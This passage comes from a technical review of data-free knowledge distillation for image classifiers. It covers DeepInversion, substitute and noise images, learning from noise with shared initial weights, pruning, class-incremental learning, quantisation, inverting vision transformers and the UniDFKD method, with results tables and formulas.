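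Continuing to synthesize images helps most when the new images target the student's mistakes, as in Adaptive DeepInversion, and when the statistics guiding the search are poor. With means and variances from a single real photograph, targeting mistakes raised the VGG-11 student's accuracy from 61.78% to 84.28%. With the teacher's stored statistics, the gain was only about six points. The new images can also look different from the old ones. On ImageNet, for example, images of handheld computers began to include hands.

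### The ImageNet experiment

In their largest test, Yin and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with 77.26% accuracy to train a second ResNet-50 from random weights. The student had the same capacity as the teacher, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the images or the training. They made all 140,000 images before training began and compared them with three other sets. They trained every student with the teacher's outputs as the only labels.

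| Images | Number | Training | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 90 epochs | 76.1% |
| COCO photographs | 127,000 | 90 epochs | 72.3% |
| DeepInversion | 140,000 | 90 epochs | 68.0% |
| BigGAN | 215,000 | 90 epochs | 64.0% |
| DeepInversion | 140,000 | 250 epochs, with mixup | 73.8% |

The student trained on real ImageNet photographs came within 1.2 points of the teacher, even though these photographs made up only about a sixth of the original training set. A couple of hundred thousand images are therefore enough if they are suitable. The student did 4.3 points better when trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, than on the synthetic images, even though the COCO set was slightly smaller.

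BigGAN is an image generator trained on ImageNet's photographs. Its images score about three times as high as DeepInversion's on the Inception score, a common measure of clarity and variety, but the student did worse when trained on them. Realistic images are evidently not always the most useful for distillation, though this is one comparison with one generator.

The student trained on synthetic images reached 73.8% after 250 epochs with mixup, 3.46 points below the teacher. Yin and colleagues lengthened the training and added mixup at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The longer run used 35 million images, counting repeats, instead of 12.6 million. Repeating an image takes less time than making a new one, which took several seconds. The 73.8% does not show that the synthetic images are better than COCO images, because the COCO student trained for only 90 epochs and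 without mixup. It would probably have improved too with the same extra training.

Anyone with a good supply of related photographs should therefore try them before inverting a network. The photographs don't need labels, but they do need to be related, as the poor result for pictures of places showed.

The teacher can help choose the photographs. *Seeing the Whole Picture* (2025), which covers networks that label every pixel of an image, runs candidate images from the open web through the teacher and keeps those whose means and variances are closest to those stored in the batch normalisation layers. Haroush and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is a sensible test for some teachers. For a CIFAR-10 teacher, the divergence from the stored statistics was about the same for CIFAR-100's photographs as for the training data, 6.6 times as high for MNIST's digits and 21.7 times as high for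 random images. But for a teacher trained on photographs of house numbers, the divergence for CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles was only 1.4 times as high as for the training data, so the test would have excluded few of them.

Frank and Davis instead use the teacher's predictions to choose images, taking equal numbers from each predicted class where they can. If the teacher assigns too few images to a class, they repeat images from that class.

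### How close the inputs must be to the real data

Frank and Davis also tested images much further from real data than those in COCO. They trained ResNet-50 teachers on several datasets and distilled each one into a fresh ResNet-18, using either the original training images or up to 50,000 substitutes. Some substitutes were patterns from shaders, short graphics programs that produce abstract textures and shapes. Others were plain coloured circles, squares and triangles, or noise with the same average colour and spread as the original data. They did not optimise any of these images against the teacher.

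| Images used for distillation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 95.98% | 78.35% | 67.14% |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 94.69% | 76.66% | 59.44% |
| Photographs of food | 93.24% | 71.45% | 40.08% |
| Shader patterns | 94.02% | 73.27% | 56.89% |
| Coloured shapes | 92.08% | 66.02% | 28.03% |
| Noise | 69.24% | 22.09% | 5.37% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 95.48% | 77.45% | 65.66% |

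A student trained on abstract shader patterns reached 94.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose classes include cats and ships. DeepInversion's images, which took far more work to make, gave 91.43% with a ResNet-34 teacher. The comparison is rough because the teachers differ, and Frank and Davis trained for longer with heavier augmentation. Still, any inversion method for small images ought to beat the rendered patterns. The patterns do worse as the task gets harder. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they fall ten points short of the original images.

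The variety of the images seems to matter more than whether they are real. When Frank and Davis distilled the CIFAR-10 teacher on photographs of aircraft, the student reached 11.39% accuracy, barely above chance and far below the result for noise. Presumably the teacher classified nearly every picture as an aeroplane, so its outputs gave the student almost no information about the other nine classes. The number of images can matter too. With a teacher trained on about 3,600 photographs of pets, the student reached 86.80% accuracy when distilled on those same photographs and 90.65% when distilled on 50,000 ImageNet photographs of the same breeds.

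The 69.24% for noise is far above the 13.55% that Yin and colleagues report for a fresh student trained on noise optimised with the class loss alone. Differences in training probably explain part of the gap. Frank and Davis used a temperature of 20, 400 epochs, mixup and strong distortions, which give even noise some variety. Optimising the noise may also have hurt Yin and colleagues' student. It makes the teacher nearly certain about every image, for reasons peculiar to that teacher, so the teacher's outputs carry little information that applies to real photographs. Even with Frank and Davis's training method, noise fails on harder tasks.

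Depth is part of the reason. *Neighbourhood Distillation* (2020) could not distil a whole ResNet-20 from Gaussian noise, but noise worked well when each piece of the network was distilled separately. With two-layer pieces and copies as large as the originals, the copying was almost perfect. A shallow piece computes a simpler function, which a copy can learn from random inputs. Haroush and colleagues had suggested a similar method, which cuts the network at its batch normalisation layers and feeds each piece noise that matches the statistics stored just before it.

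### Learning from noise with shared starting weights

In one setting, a student learns surprisingly well from pure noise. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a small network to classify MNIST digits and gave it three extra outputs unrelated to the digits. They then trained a student on noise to reproduce only those three outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student classified over 50% of the test digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

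Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra.

1. Create one set of random weights and give it to both teacher and student.
2. Train the teacher for five epochs on real digits, using only its ten digit outputs in the loss.
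3. Generate 60,000 images of uniform noise.
4. Train the student for five epochs to match the teacher's three extra outputs on the noise.
5. Test the student on real digits, using the ten digit outputs that nobody trained.

Accuracy averaged 55.28%, but individual runs ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) reports 54.3% with a wider network.

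The shared starting weights are essential. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a version with one hidden layer, 20 extra outputs and Gaussian noise. The student reached 75.16% when it started from the teacher's initial weights and 9.52% when it started from different ones.

A single training step shows why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $g$ the gradient of the digit loss there. One small step of size $\eta_T$ moves the teacher's weights by $d = -\eta_T\, g$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the extra outputs, on the noise images, with respect to the weights. To a first approximation, the teacher's extra outputs now differ from the student's by $J d$. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

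$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J d$$

and its own digit loss changes by about

$$g \cdot \Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\, d^{\top} J^{\top} J d = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\, \|J d\|^2$$

This can't be positive, so matching the extra outputs lowers the digit loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever the noise looks like. If the student starts from different weights, the whole difference between the two networks replaces $d$. Most of that difference comes from their random starting points and is unrelated to digits.

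Real training takes thousands of steps, so the argument is only suggestive. Kitkana and Arora measured the angle between the two gradients throughout training and found the predicted effect, although it was tiny. The gradients pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps, and the average cosine was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed along the digit gradient, accuracy fell to 10.14%, but the student still matched the extra outputs just as well.

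The teacher's weights must also stay fairly close to their initial values. When Chauhan and Shah trained the teacher with a learning rate of 0.001, it reached 96.2% and its student 49.9%. At 0.01, the teacher still reached 94.8%, but its weights had moved much further and the student fell to 10.4%.

Noise is still not a general substitute for synthetic images. Published networks rarely come with their initial weights, and a smaller student could not use them anyway. Even in this favourable case, accuracy of about 55% is poor for MNIST, where Nayak and colleagues' optimised images gave a student 98.77%. The experiment does suggest that a student closely related to its teacher can learn from worse images than a newly initialised one can. This matters for the uses below, because in all of them the student begins as a copy of the trained teacher.

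### Pruning

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing some of its filters. If a weight $w$ has gradient $g$, setting it to zero changes the loss by about $-gw$, so Yin and colleagues score a filter by $(gw)^2$ and remove those with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.01, while a larger weight of 1 with a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.0001. The loss is the divergence between the teacher's outputs and those of the pruned copy, so computing it requires images but no labels. After pruning, they fine-tune the network on the same images for 30 epochs.

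"Dreaming to Distill" tested data-free pruning on a ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy. The synthetic set had 165,000 DeepInversion images, plus about 25,000 adaptive images generated in two further rounds using the pruned student.

| Images | A fifth of filters removed | Half of filters removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ImageNet photographs | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| COCO photographs | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| BigGAN | 73.7% | 63.0% |
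| DeepInversion with adaptive images | 73.3% | 60.7% |
| DeepInversion | 72.0% | 55.9% |
| 9,900 PASCAL VOC photographs | 70.8% | 54.4% |

Removing half the filters cuts the computation by 71% and, without fine-tuning, leaves an accuracy of 1.9%. Fine-tuning on the synthetic images restores most of the lost accuracy, but the result is nine points below that with real ImageNet photographs. The gap is 1.6 points when a fifth of the filters are removed, so image quality matters more when more of the network has to be rebuilt. COCO again beats the synthetic images in both cases, while PASCAL VOC, a similar but much smaller collection, does not.

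The figures in every row are a little optimistic, because Yin and colleagues tried temperatures of 5, 10 and 15 and reported whichever gave the best result on real validation images. They also tried adding each filter's running time to its score. With about a fifth of the filters removed, this raised the result for synthetic images from 73.3% to 74.0% and made the network slightly faster.

### Adding classes to a trained network

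A network trained on new classes tends to forget the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to keep some of the old data and mix it with the new, but synthetic images can replace the old data.

Yin and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and added 200 species of bird. They made 250 synthetic images for each old class, copied the network and gave the copy 200 new outputs. Writing $p_o$ for the old network's probabilities, $p_k$ for the copy's, $\hat{x}$ for a synthetic image and $x$ for a real photograph of bird species $y$, the loss is

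$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_o(\hat{x}),\, p_k(\hat{x})\big) - \log p_k(y \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_o(x),\, p_k(x)\big)$$

The first term preserves what the copy learned about the old classes, and the second trains it on the new ones. The third compares the two networks' predictions for the bird photographs over the old classes only, so that the copy changes those predictions no more than necessary.

| Source of old-class images | Old classes | Birds | Average |
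|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, teacher's outputs | 68.09% | 70.16% | 69.12% |
| DeepInversion | 65.54% | 69.68% | 67.61% |
| DeepDream | 56.02% | 69.97% | 63.00% |
| None (an earlier method, LwF.MC) | 53.98% | 41.30% | 47.64% |

DeepInversion comes within 1.5 points of real data on average, and nearly all the shortfall is on the old classes. DeepDream's images do far better here than they did with a fresh student on CIFAR-10, which fits the idea that a copied network can be trained with worse images than a fresh one. When the new classes were 102 kinds of flower, DeepInversion averaged 80.85%, slightly above the 80.71% for real photographs.

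The method worked less well when old and new classes were alike. Yin and colleagues also split CIFAR and ImageNet into random groups of classes and added one group after another. The results were no better than LwF.MC's, and sometimes slightly worse. They suspect that synthetic images replace old data well only if the new classes look different. A plausible explanation is that the old classes appear only in synthetic images and the new ones only in photographs. A network can then separate a synthetic cat from a photographed lynx by texture or background, but that shortcut fails when both are photographs.

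*InvCoSS* (Luo, Rui and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to medical images and to networks trained without class labels. Its network learns from clinical reports, X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and microscope slides in turn, by predicting hidden parts of each input. After each stage, a generator produces synthetic images from the network, and these replace the 5% of real images that an earlier method kept. Without class labels to guide the generator, the images easily become alike, so an extra penalty pushes their features apart.

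Across nine medical tasks, the average score was 89.17 with synthetic images and 89.03 with stored real ones. The difference is too small to favour either, and real images scored higher on several tasks. Luo and colleagues replaced only the images and kept a store of real clinical text. The best method that used no old data scored 86.88.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 32. It needs images for calibration, which finds the range of values each layer produces. 4-bit numbers have only 16 levels. If a layer's values run from 0 to 6, the levels are 0.4 apart, but if unrealistic images cause a value of 30, the levels end up 2 apart and most ordinary values are rounded badly. At very low precision, calibration isn't enough, and the network also needs fine-tuning on the images, with the original network as the teacher.

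The choice of images matters little when calibrating a network to 8 bits. Haroush and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 with a full-precision accuracy of 69.75%. Its 8-bit accuracy was 69.63% when they calibrated it on real photographs, 69.55% on images that matched the stored statistics and 68.94% on Gaussian noise. The choice mattered much more when they reduced most layers to 4 bits and fine-tuned with ten images per class.

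| Fine-tuning images | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 68.63% | 68.5% | 71.08% |
| Matched to stored statistics | 67.98% | 66.4% | 71.26% |
| Made with the class loss and smoothness only | 62.8% | 53.13% | 63.98% |
| Gaussian noise | 63.98% | 36.95% | 63.59% |
| Full-precision accuracy | 69.75% | 71.88% | 74.65% |

Images matched to the statistics work almost as well as real ones on all three networks. Using ten times as many images raised ResNet-18's accuracy only from 67.98% to 68.14%, though a student trained from scratch may well need more variety than a quantised copy. Noise works fairly well on two of the networks, but on the smaller CIFAR networks it worked only after Haroush and colleagues froze the batch normalisation layers. Otherwise those layers update their averages to fit the noise, and the network then handles real photographs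 badly.

*ZeroQ* (2020), by Cai, Yao and colleagues, also matches stored statistics. Yin and colleagues report that it lost less than 0.2% accuracy on networks including ResNets and MobileNetV2. The loss was probably this small because the setting was milder than in Li and colleagues' comparison, which applied the same 4-bit quantisation procedure with three sets of images. In that comparison, MobileNetV2 reached 49.83% accuracy with ZeroQ's images, 59.81% with those from Haroush and colleagues' method, and 64.01% with MixMix's. On the larger ResNet-50, accuracy with MixMix's images was within 0.14 points of accuracy with real photographs.

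Results also depend on which network the images come from. When Li and colleagues quantised MobileNetV2 with images made from ResNet-50, it scored about four points lower than with its own images, and ResNet-50 also did worse with MobileNetV2's images. For someone with a single network to quantise, it is therefore better to invert that network, even if a ready-made synthetic set from another one is available.

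## Teachers without batch normalisation

DeepInversion's statistics penalty needs a stored mean and variance for every channel, and layer normalisation stores neither. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt both use layer normalisation, so someone inverting them can measure the means and variances of the synthetic images but has no targets to compare them with. The layer's learned shift doesn't provide a target for the mean. In batch normalisation, the shift equals the channel's average output over a training batch. Layer normalisation instead centres each input across its channels, so one channel may have higher values than the others for every image in the dataset, and its shift doesn't show this.

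### How much accuracy is lost

He and colleagues measured the damage on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They trained the same student, a small vision transformer, on images made from three teachers, and used the statistics penalty only where the teacher had batch-normalisation statistics to match.

| Method | ResNet-34 teacher | Vision transformer teacher | ConvNeXt teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 15.58% | 3.60% | 5.06% |
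| Fast | 49.83% | 13.34% | 7.65% |
| CMI | 57.30% | 23.56% | 9.16% |
| NAYER | 66.54% | 39.30% | 11.74% |
| Student trained on real photographs | 83.20% | 83.20% | 83.20% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 85.92% | 85.06% | 88.98% |

The ConvNeXt classifies best of the three teachers but produces the worst student with every method except DeepInversion, which fails almost completely with both the transformer and the ConvNeXt. Careless tuning is unlikely to explain this, because He and colleagues searched over each older method's settings and trained all the students in the same way. The problem also occurs on easier datasets, where replacing the ResNet-34 with the ConvNeXt lowers the accuracy of NAYER's student by 56 points on CIFAR-10 and 36 on CIFAR-100.

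The missing statistics may not explain the whole drop in performance. When the student was a small ConvNeXt instead of a transformer, training on NAYER's images from the ConvNeXt teacher gave 39.10%. Those images probably contain some information that is specific to the ConvNeXt design and useful only to a student that shares it.

### Random changes instead of penalties

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) dropped the penalties in *Plug-In Inversion*, objecting that DeepInversion's penalty weights need retuning for every network. Their search minimises only the class loss, but it randomly alters the image before each pass through the network, so patterns that depend on exact pixel values do little to reduce the loss.

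The search begins with a small, low-resolution patch. After 400 steps it enlarges the patch, surrounds it with fresh noise and optimises the result, and it goes through seven such stages. This keeps the object in the middle, whereas an ordinary search tends to scatter pieces of it towards the edges. At each step the search also displaces the image slightly and changes its colours with an operation called ColorShift:

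$$\text{ColorShift}(x) = \sigma x - \mu, \qquad \mu \sim U(-1, 1), \quad \sigma = e^{u}, \quad u \sim U(-1, 1)$$

$U(-1, 1)$ means a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, separately for each colour channel, so $\sigma$ lies between 0.37 and 2.72. With $\sigma = 2$ and $\mu = 0.5$, for example, pixels of 0.2 and 0.6 become −0.1 and 0.7. The second pixel is still brighter, but both colours have changed. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that these changes force the search to build recognisable shapes, because natural-looking colours no longer produce a high score. To steady the search, they average the loss over up to 32 differently coloured copies.

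They chose the settings on a ResNet-50 and then used them on dozens of other networks, changing only the number of copies when memory ran short. To test the method, they made one image per ImageNet class and ran other classifiers on the images. The classifiers correctly classified 77.0% of the images made from a vision transformer, compared with 35.2% for DeepDream. With ResMLP, which processes patches using only fully connected layers, the new method did slightly worse than DeepDream, at 49.2% against 51.3%.

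Ghiasi and colleagues evaluated the images but did not train students on them, so the method's value for distillation is unknown. It would also be slow, because one image requires 89,600 passes through the network (seven stages of 400 steps, with 32 copies at each step).

### Optimising only some of the patches

Any pixel search on a transformer takes a lot of computation. A vision transformer cuts its input into square patches, usually 16 pixels wide, so an image 224 pixels square gives 196 of them. It turns each patch into a vector called a token and adds a class token, which it uses to predict the class. In every layer, attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. With $N$ patches and vectors of length $d$, the attention part of a layer takes about $4Nd^2 + 2N^2d$ operations and the rest about $8Nd^2$. *Patch Rebirth* (Heo and Choi, 2025) reports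 that generating 128 images takes about an hour on one GPU with DeiT-Base, a widely used vision transformer that also comes in Small and Tiny versions.

Transformers do offer a way to save time. Each token carries a code for its position, so the network still works if some patches are missing. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Model Inversion*, therefore stop optimising the patches that seem to matter least:

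1. Start an ordinary search over the whole image, using the class loss and a smoothness penalty.
2. At steps 50, 100, 200 and 300, rank the remaining patches by the attention weight the class token gives them in the last layer.
3. Drop the lowest 30% each time, which leaves about 47 of the 196 patches.
4. Optimise those until step 4,000, and train the student on them alone.

Background patches contributed very little to the search. Optimising them lowered the class loss only from 10.78 to 10.69, while optimising the foreground patches lowered it to 0.12. Hu and colleagues also argue that backgrounds can harm the student. If a teacher associates waterbirds with the sea, its synthetic waterbirds may appear against the sea, and the student may learn to rely on the water. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, had counted the water in their synthetic catamaran images as a success.

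Dropping patches made the search 3.79 times faster on DeiT-Base and 2.57 times faster on DeiT-Tiny. The images also worked well for quantisation. Calibrated with 32 images, an 8-bit DeiT-Base scored 79.63% with sparse images and 78.58% with full ones, against 81.85% at full precision. Calibrating with Gaussian noise gave 14.72%. Noise had been nearly good enough for an 8-bit ResNet-18, so the choice of calibration images can matter much more for a transformer, at least when each range is simply set from the smallest and largest activations.

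In distillation on CIFAR-10, using sparse images raised a DeiT-Tiny student's accuracy from 69.51% to 90.08%, almost level with its teacher's. On CIFAR-100, the same change made almost no difference. All these students were pretrained on ImageNet's real photographs, and Hu and colleagues trained only their final layers. The synthetic images were therefore used only to map existing features to new classes, which is far easier than learning visual features from random weights.

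Heo and Choi doubted that the dropped patches were useless. They kept 24% of the patches to the end of the search and compared four ways of choosing them. The students scored 92.52% with the highest-attention patches, 92.75% with the lowest-attention patches, 92.74% with random patches and 92.74% with patches from the top of the image. A patch that looks uninformative early can evidently become informative if the search continues. In one image where they kept only the top, nothing was recognisable after 2,000 steps, but a bee had appeared by step 4,000.

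Their method reverses the earlier choice by removing the *most* important patches, saving them as a finished sparse image and continuing to optimise the rest. With 196 patches and 4,000 steps, it can detach 49 patches after every 1,000 steps and so get four images from one search. The search optimises 196, 147, 98 and then 49 patches for 1,000 steps each, a total of 490,000 patch updates, or 122,500 per image. Optimising the same 49 patches for all 4,000 steps would take 196,000 updates per image, and optimising a full image would take 784,000.

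The table gives Heo and Choi's results on CIFAR-100 with a DeiT-Base teacher, which scored 80.6%. Speeds are for producing about 128 images at a time.

| Method | Patches per image | Steps per second | DeiT-Tiny student | DeiT-Base student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 100% | 1.10 | 54.90% | 79.76% |
| Sparse inversion | 24% | 3.92 | 24.31% | 77.55% |
| Patch rebirth, two images | 50% | 2.88 | 54.57% | 79.98% |
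| Patch rebirth, four images | 25% | 6.40 | 43.32% | 79.57% |
| Patch rebirth, seven images | 14% | 11.81 | 21.27% | 78.46% |

Splitting each image in two more than doubles the speed with almost no loss of accuracy. Finer splits work well for a large student but not a small one. The results also conflict with the claim that backgrounds are harmful. On CIFAR-10, Heo and Choi's DeiT-Tiny student reached 76.67% with full images and 55.22% with sparse inversion, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. Neither result settles the question, because the two experiments used different teachers and Heo and Choi fine-tuned their students rather than training only the last layer.

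Another experiment trained a DeiT-Base student only on synthetic images of one CIFAR-10 class, aeroplanes. The student correctly classified 93.84% of test images from all ten classes. This probably worked because images detached early do not yet clearly resemble aeroplanes, so the teacher assigns some probability to other classes, and the student learns from those probabilities. Hinton and colleagues' student learned about the missing 3s in a similar way. Training on images from the last detachment, when the teacher was most confident, gave a lower accuracy of 90.35%.

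Neither method replaces the missing batch-normalisation statistics. Both speed up a search guided by the class loss and smoothness, and both rely on students already pretrained on ImageNet. When He and colleagues trained a DeiT-Tiny from random weights on full inverted images, using a DeiT-Small teacher, it reached 14.51% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

### Statistics saved by the data's owner

Someone who still has the training data can record the statistics that layer normalisation doesn't keep. In their work on medical images, Luo and colleagues run the whole dataset through the transformer once after the last epoch of training and save the mean and variance of each block's output. A generator later makes images that match the saved values, using the same penalty as DeepInversion.

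The dataset is too large to process at once, so they merge the statistics batch by batch. If the images so far number $N$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a new batch has $n$ images with mean $\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$, the combined variance is

$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + n\sigma_b^2}{N + n} + \frac{Nn}{(N + n)^2}\,(\mu - \mu_b)^2$$

Suppose two batches of 100 images each have a variance of 1, but their means are 2 and 4. The combined variance is 1 + 0.25 × (4 − 2)² = 2. Averaging the two variances would give 1, because it ignores the difference between the means.

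Luo and colleagues record a separate mean and variance for every channel at every position, whereas a batch normalisation layer averages over positions as well as images. With 196 patches and 768 channels, that makes 150,528 means per block. The records still take up between 7 and 590 times less space than the real images that an earlier method kept, depending on the type of scan.

The medical results suggest that this works, since they were about as good as those with stored real images. But every run in Luo and colleagues' comparison of components used the statistics, so it is unclear how much the statistics contributed. The owner may not need to save so much. Yin and colleagues got most of the benefit from 100 photographs, and for a vision transformer, the deepest block's statistics did almost as well as those from all the blocks.

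But only the owner can compute these averages, and only before deleting the data, because they depend on the training images as well as the weights. Someone who downloads a transformer whose makers didn't save them can't use this method. Like Lopes and colleagues' stored metadata, it is also open to the objection that it is not completely data-free.

### UniDFKD: class descriptions in every block

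In August 2026 He and colleagues proposed UniDFKD, which trains a generator without stored statistics. They had used a block-by-block test to trace the value of such statistics to the deepest layers, where activations separate the classes, and they looked for other ways to supply that kind of information.

One source is language, in the form of captions. The language model DeepSeek-V4 writes 200 short captions for each class name, describing different scenes and viewpoints, and a text encoder turns them into vectors. To remove captions that stray from the class, He and colleagues group the vectors into seven clusters and keep the 15 nearest each centre, or 105 per class. Each synthetic image gets one of these vectors, $c$, chosen at random.

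NAYER gives its text vector to the generator only at the input, and the vector's influence fades over the many layers needed for a large image. UniDFKD feeds $c$ into every block $j$ of the generator:

$$h_j = \gamma_j(c) \odot \text{Norm}(\tilde{h}_j) + \beta_j(c)$$

Here $\tilde{h}_j$ is the block's output before normalisation. The formula is the same as for an ordinary normalisation layer, except that the scale $\gamma_j$ and shift $\beta_j$ are computed from the caption instead of being fixed after training. On CIFAR-10, with DeiT-Small as teacher and DeiT-Tiny as student, this gave 89.77% accuracy, compared with 87.61% when the same vectors entered only at the input. Leaving the stray captions in lowered accuracy to 89.09%.

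### A map of where the class evidence lies

The class loss has a blind spot that the captions don't cover. Many classifiers average their last features over all positions and then multiply by the final layer's weights. Doing the multiplication first gives a map of how much each position contributes to each class:

$$M = R\,W$$

where $R$ holds the features at each position and $W$ the final layer's weights. The average of the map over positions is the logit, apart from a constant. If an image has two positions, a map of (5, 0) and a map of (2.5, 2.5) both average 2.5. The class loss is the same for both, so it can't stop the evidence for "dog" from spreading over the whole background.

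Photographers usually put their subject near the middle. UniDFKD turns this into a prior, a smooth hump on the grid of positions:

$$\pi_{ij} = B + A\,e^{-d_{ij}/2}, \qquad d_{ij} = \Big(\frac{i - \mu_x}{\sigma_x}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{j - \mu_y}{\sigma_y}\Big)^2$$

The peak $(\mu_x, \mu_y)$ moves randomly around the centre from batch to batch, by up to two positions each way on a transformer's 14 × 14 grid. The widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ vary between two and three positions, $A$ is 1, and the floor $B$ is at most 0.3. After setting negative entries to zero, the method averages the maps over the batch to get $\bar{M}_k$ for each of $K$ classes and compares their shape with the hump:

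$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSA}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \big(1 - \cos(\bar{M}_k, \pi)\big)$$

The generator minimises the class loss plus five times this term. With a row of three positions and a prior of (0.5, 1, 0.5), the term is zero for a map of (1, 2, 1), because it ignores overall scale. It is 0.06 for a flat map of (1, 1, 1) and 0.59 for a map with all its evidence at the left edge. Since the term applies to the batch average, a single image may still have its object off-centre.

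He and colleagues tested how much the centre matters by trying other prior shapes on three teacher–student pairs. The hump averaged 94.29%, a flat prior 93.79%, and an inverted hump, which pushes the evidence to the borders, 90.67%. A wrong prior clearly hurts, but the hump is only half a point better than assuming nothing about the centre. This small gap is reassuring for microscope slides, satellite pictures and factory inspection, where they concede that a central subject is a poor assumption and suggest a flat prior instead.

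### Matching the student's map to the teacher's

The same map serves again when the student trains. Besides matching the teacher's probabilities, the student has to find its evidence in the same places:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \mathrm{KL}(p_T, p_S) + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSD}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SSD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}} \left[ \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \big(1 - \cos(M_k^T, M_k^S)\big) \right]$$

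This time the comparison is image by image. He and colleagues use an example to show why matching outputs alone may not be enough. Suppose the object in every synthetic image gives a signal of 1 for its class, the background gives a signal of 2 for the same class, and the teacher uses only the object. A student with weights $w_o$ for the object and $w_b$ for the background copies the teacher perfectly whenever $w_o + 2w_b = 1$. Gradient descent from zero arrives at $w_o = 0.2$ and $w_b = 0.4$. For a real photograph of a cat against a background that suggests "ship", the student outputs 0.2 for cat and 0.8 for ship. If real backgrounds are unrelated to their objects, the student performs at chance. The teacher's map has no evidence in the background, so matching the student's map to it forces $w_b$ to zero.

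Trained students behave roughly as expected from the example. On 1,000 real CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine similarity between the teacher's map and the student's was 0.87 with UniDFKD and 0.51 with NAYER. When He and colleagues paired each teacher map with the student's map for a different image of the same class, the average for UniDFKD fell to 0.40, so the student had learned more than to focus on the centre of every image.

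### What UniDFKD achieves

The ablation uses the same pair of transformers on CIFAR-10. A student trained on real photographs reaches 94.01%.

| Parts in use | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.45% |
| Captions | 89.77% |
| Centre prior | 87.51% |
| Map matching | 88.29% |
| Captions and centre prior | 90.51% |
| Captions and map matching | 92.53% |
| Centre prior and map matching | 92.69% |
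| All | 93.91% |

Each part helps on its own, but their gains overlap. The centre prior adds five points to the bare method but less than 1.5 points to the version with captions and map matching.

On the 100-class ImageNet subset, the results were as follows.

| Teacher | Student | NAYER | UniDFKD | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 78.60% | 83.08% | 84.72% |
| ResNet-34 | Vision transformer | 66.54% | 70.32% | 83.20% |
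| ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt | 39.10% | 83.40% | 86.27% |
| ConvNeXt | Vision transformer | 11.74% | 68.36% | 83.20% |
| Vision transformer | Vision transformer | 39.30% | 71.16% | 83.20% |
| Vision transformer | ResNet-18 | 28.52% | 66.72% | 84.72% |
| Swin | Swin | 29.76% | 71.00% | 88.30% |
| Swin | ConvNeXt | 57.86% | 78.72% | 86.27% |

Swin is a transformer that applies attention within small windows. With the ConvNeXt teacher and transformer student, where NAYER had almost completely failed, UniDFKD reaches 68.36%. Across all three datasets, its average lead over NAYER is 17.23 points when teacher and student belong to the same family and 24.49 when they don't. These averages combine ResNet teachers, where the lead is about 2 points, with all the others, where it is about 27.

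For most pairs with a transformer as teacher or student, the student still scores 12 to 18 points below one trained on real data. The true gap may be larger, because the real-data students learned from labels without a teacher. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34 teacher, UniDFKD's transformer student scored higher than the one trained on real data, 74.59% to 73.80%, probably because soft outputs help a small transformer. All the accuracies are the best reached at any point in training, and identifying that point requires real labelled images.

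On the full ImageNet, a DeiT-Tiny student trained on a synthetic set 5% the size of the original training set reached 36.32% accuracy, about twice NAYER's 18.27% but still far too low for practical use. On CIFAR-10, the whole process took 3.36 hours, compared with 5.69 for NAYER.

### Whether it works for any architecture

He et al. call UniDFKD "architecture-agnostic". Its losses are the same for every network once the map exists, but the steps for making the map differ between network families.

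| Architecture | How to get the features for the map |
|---|---|
| ResNet | Take the last feature map before pooling |
| Swin | Take the last tokens after the final layer normalisation |
| ConvNeXt | Apply the final normalisation, which normally follows pooling, at each position, using the pooled features' standard deviation |
| Vision transformer | Split the class token's last attention update into the contribution of each patch |

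For the vision transformer, the map is only an approximation. Its average doesn't equal the logit, because the class token passes through further layers before reaching the classifier. Anyone using a new kind of network, as teacher or student, must work out a suitable map for it. When the teacher has batch normalisation, UniDFKD keeps the old statistics penalty, so its ResNet results don't show how well the new terms would work as a replacement for that penalty.

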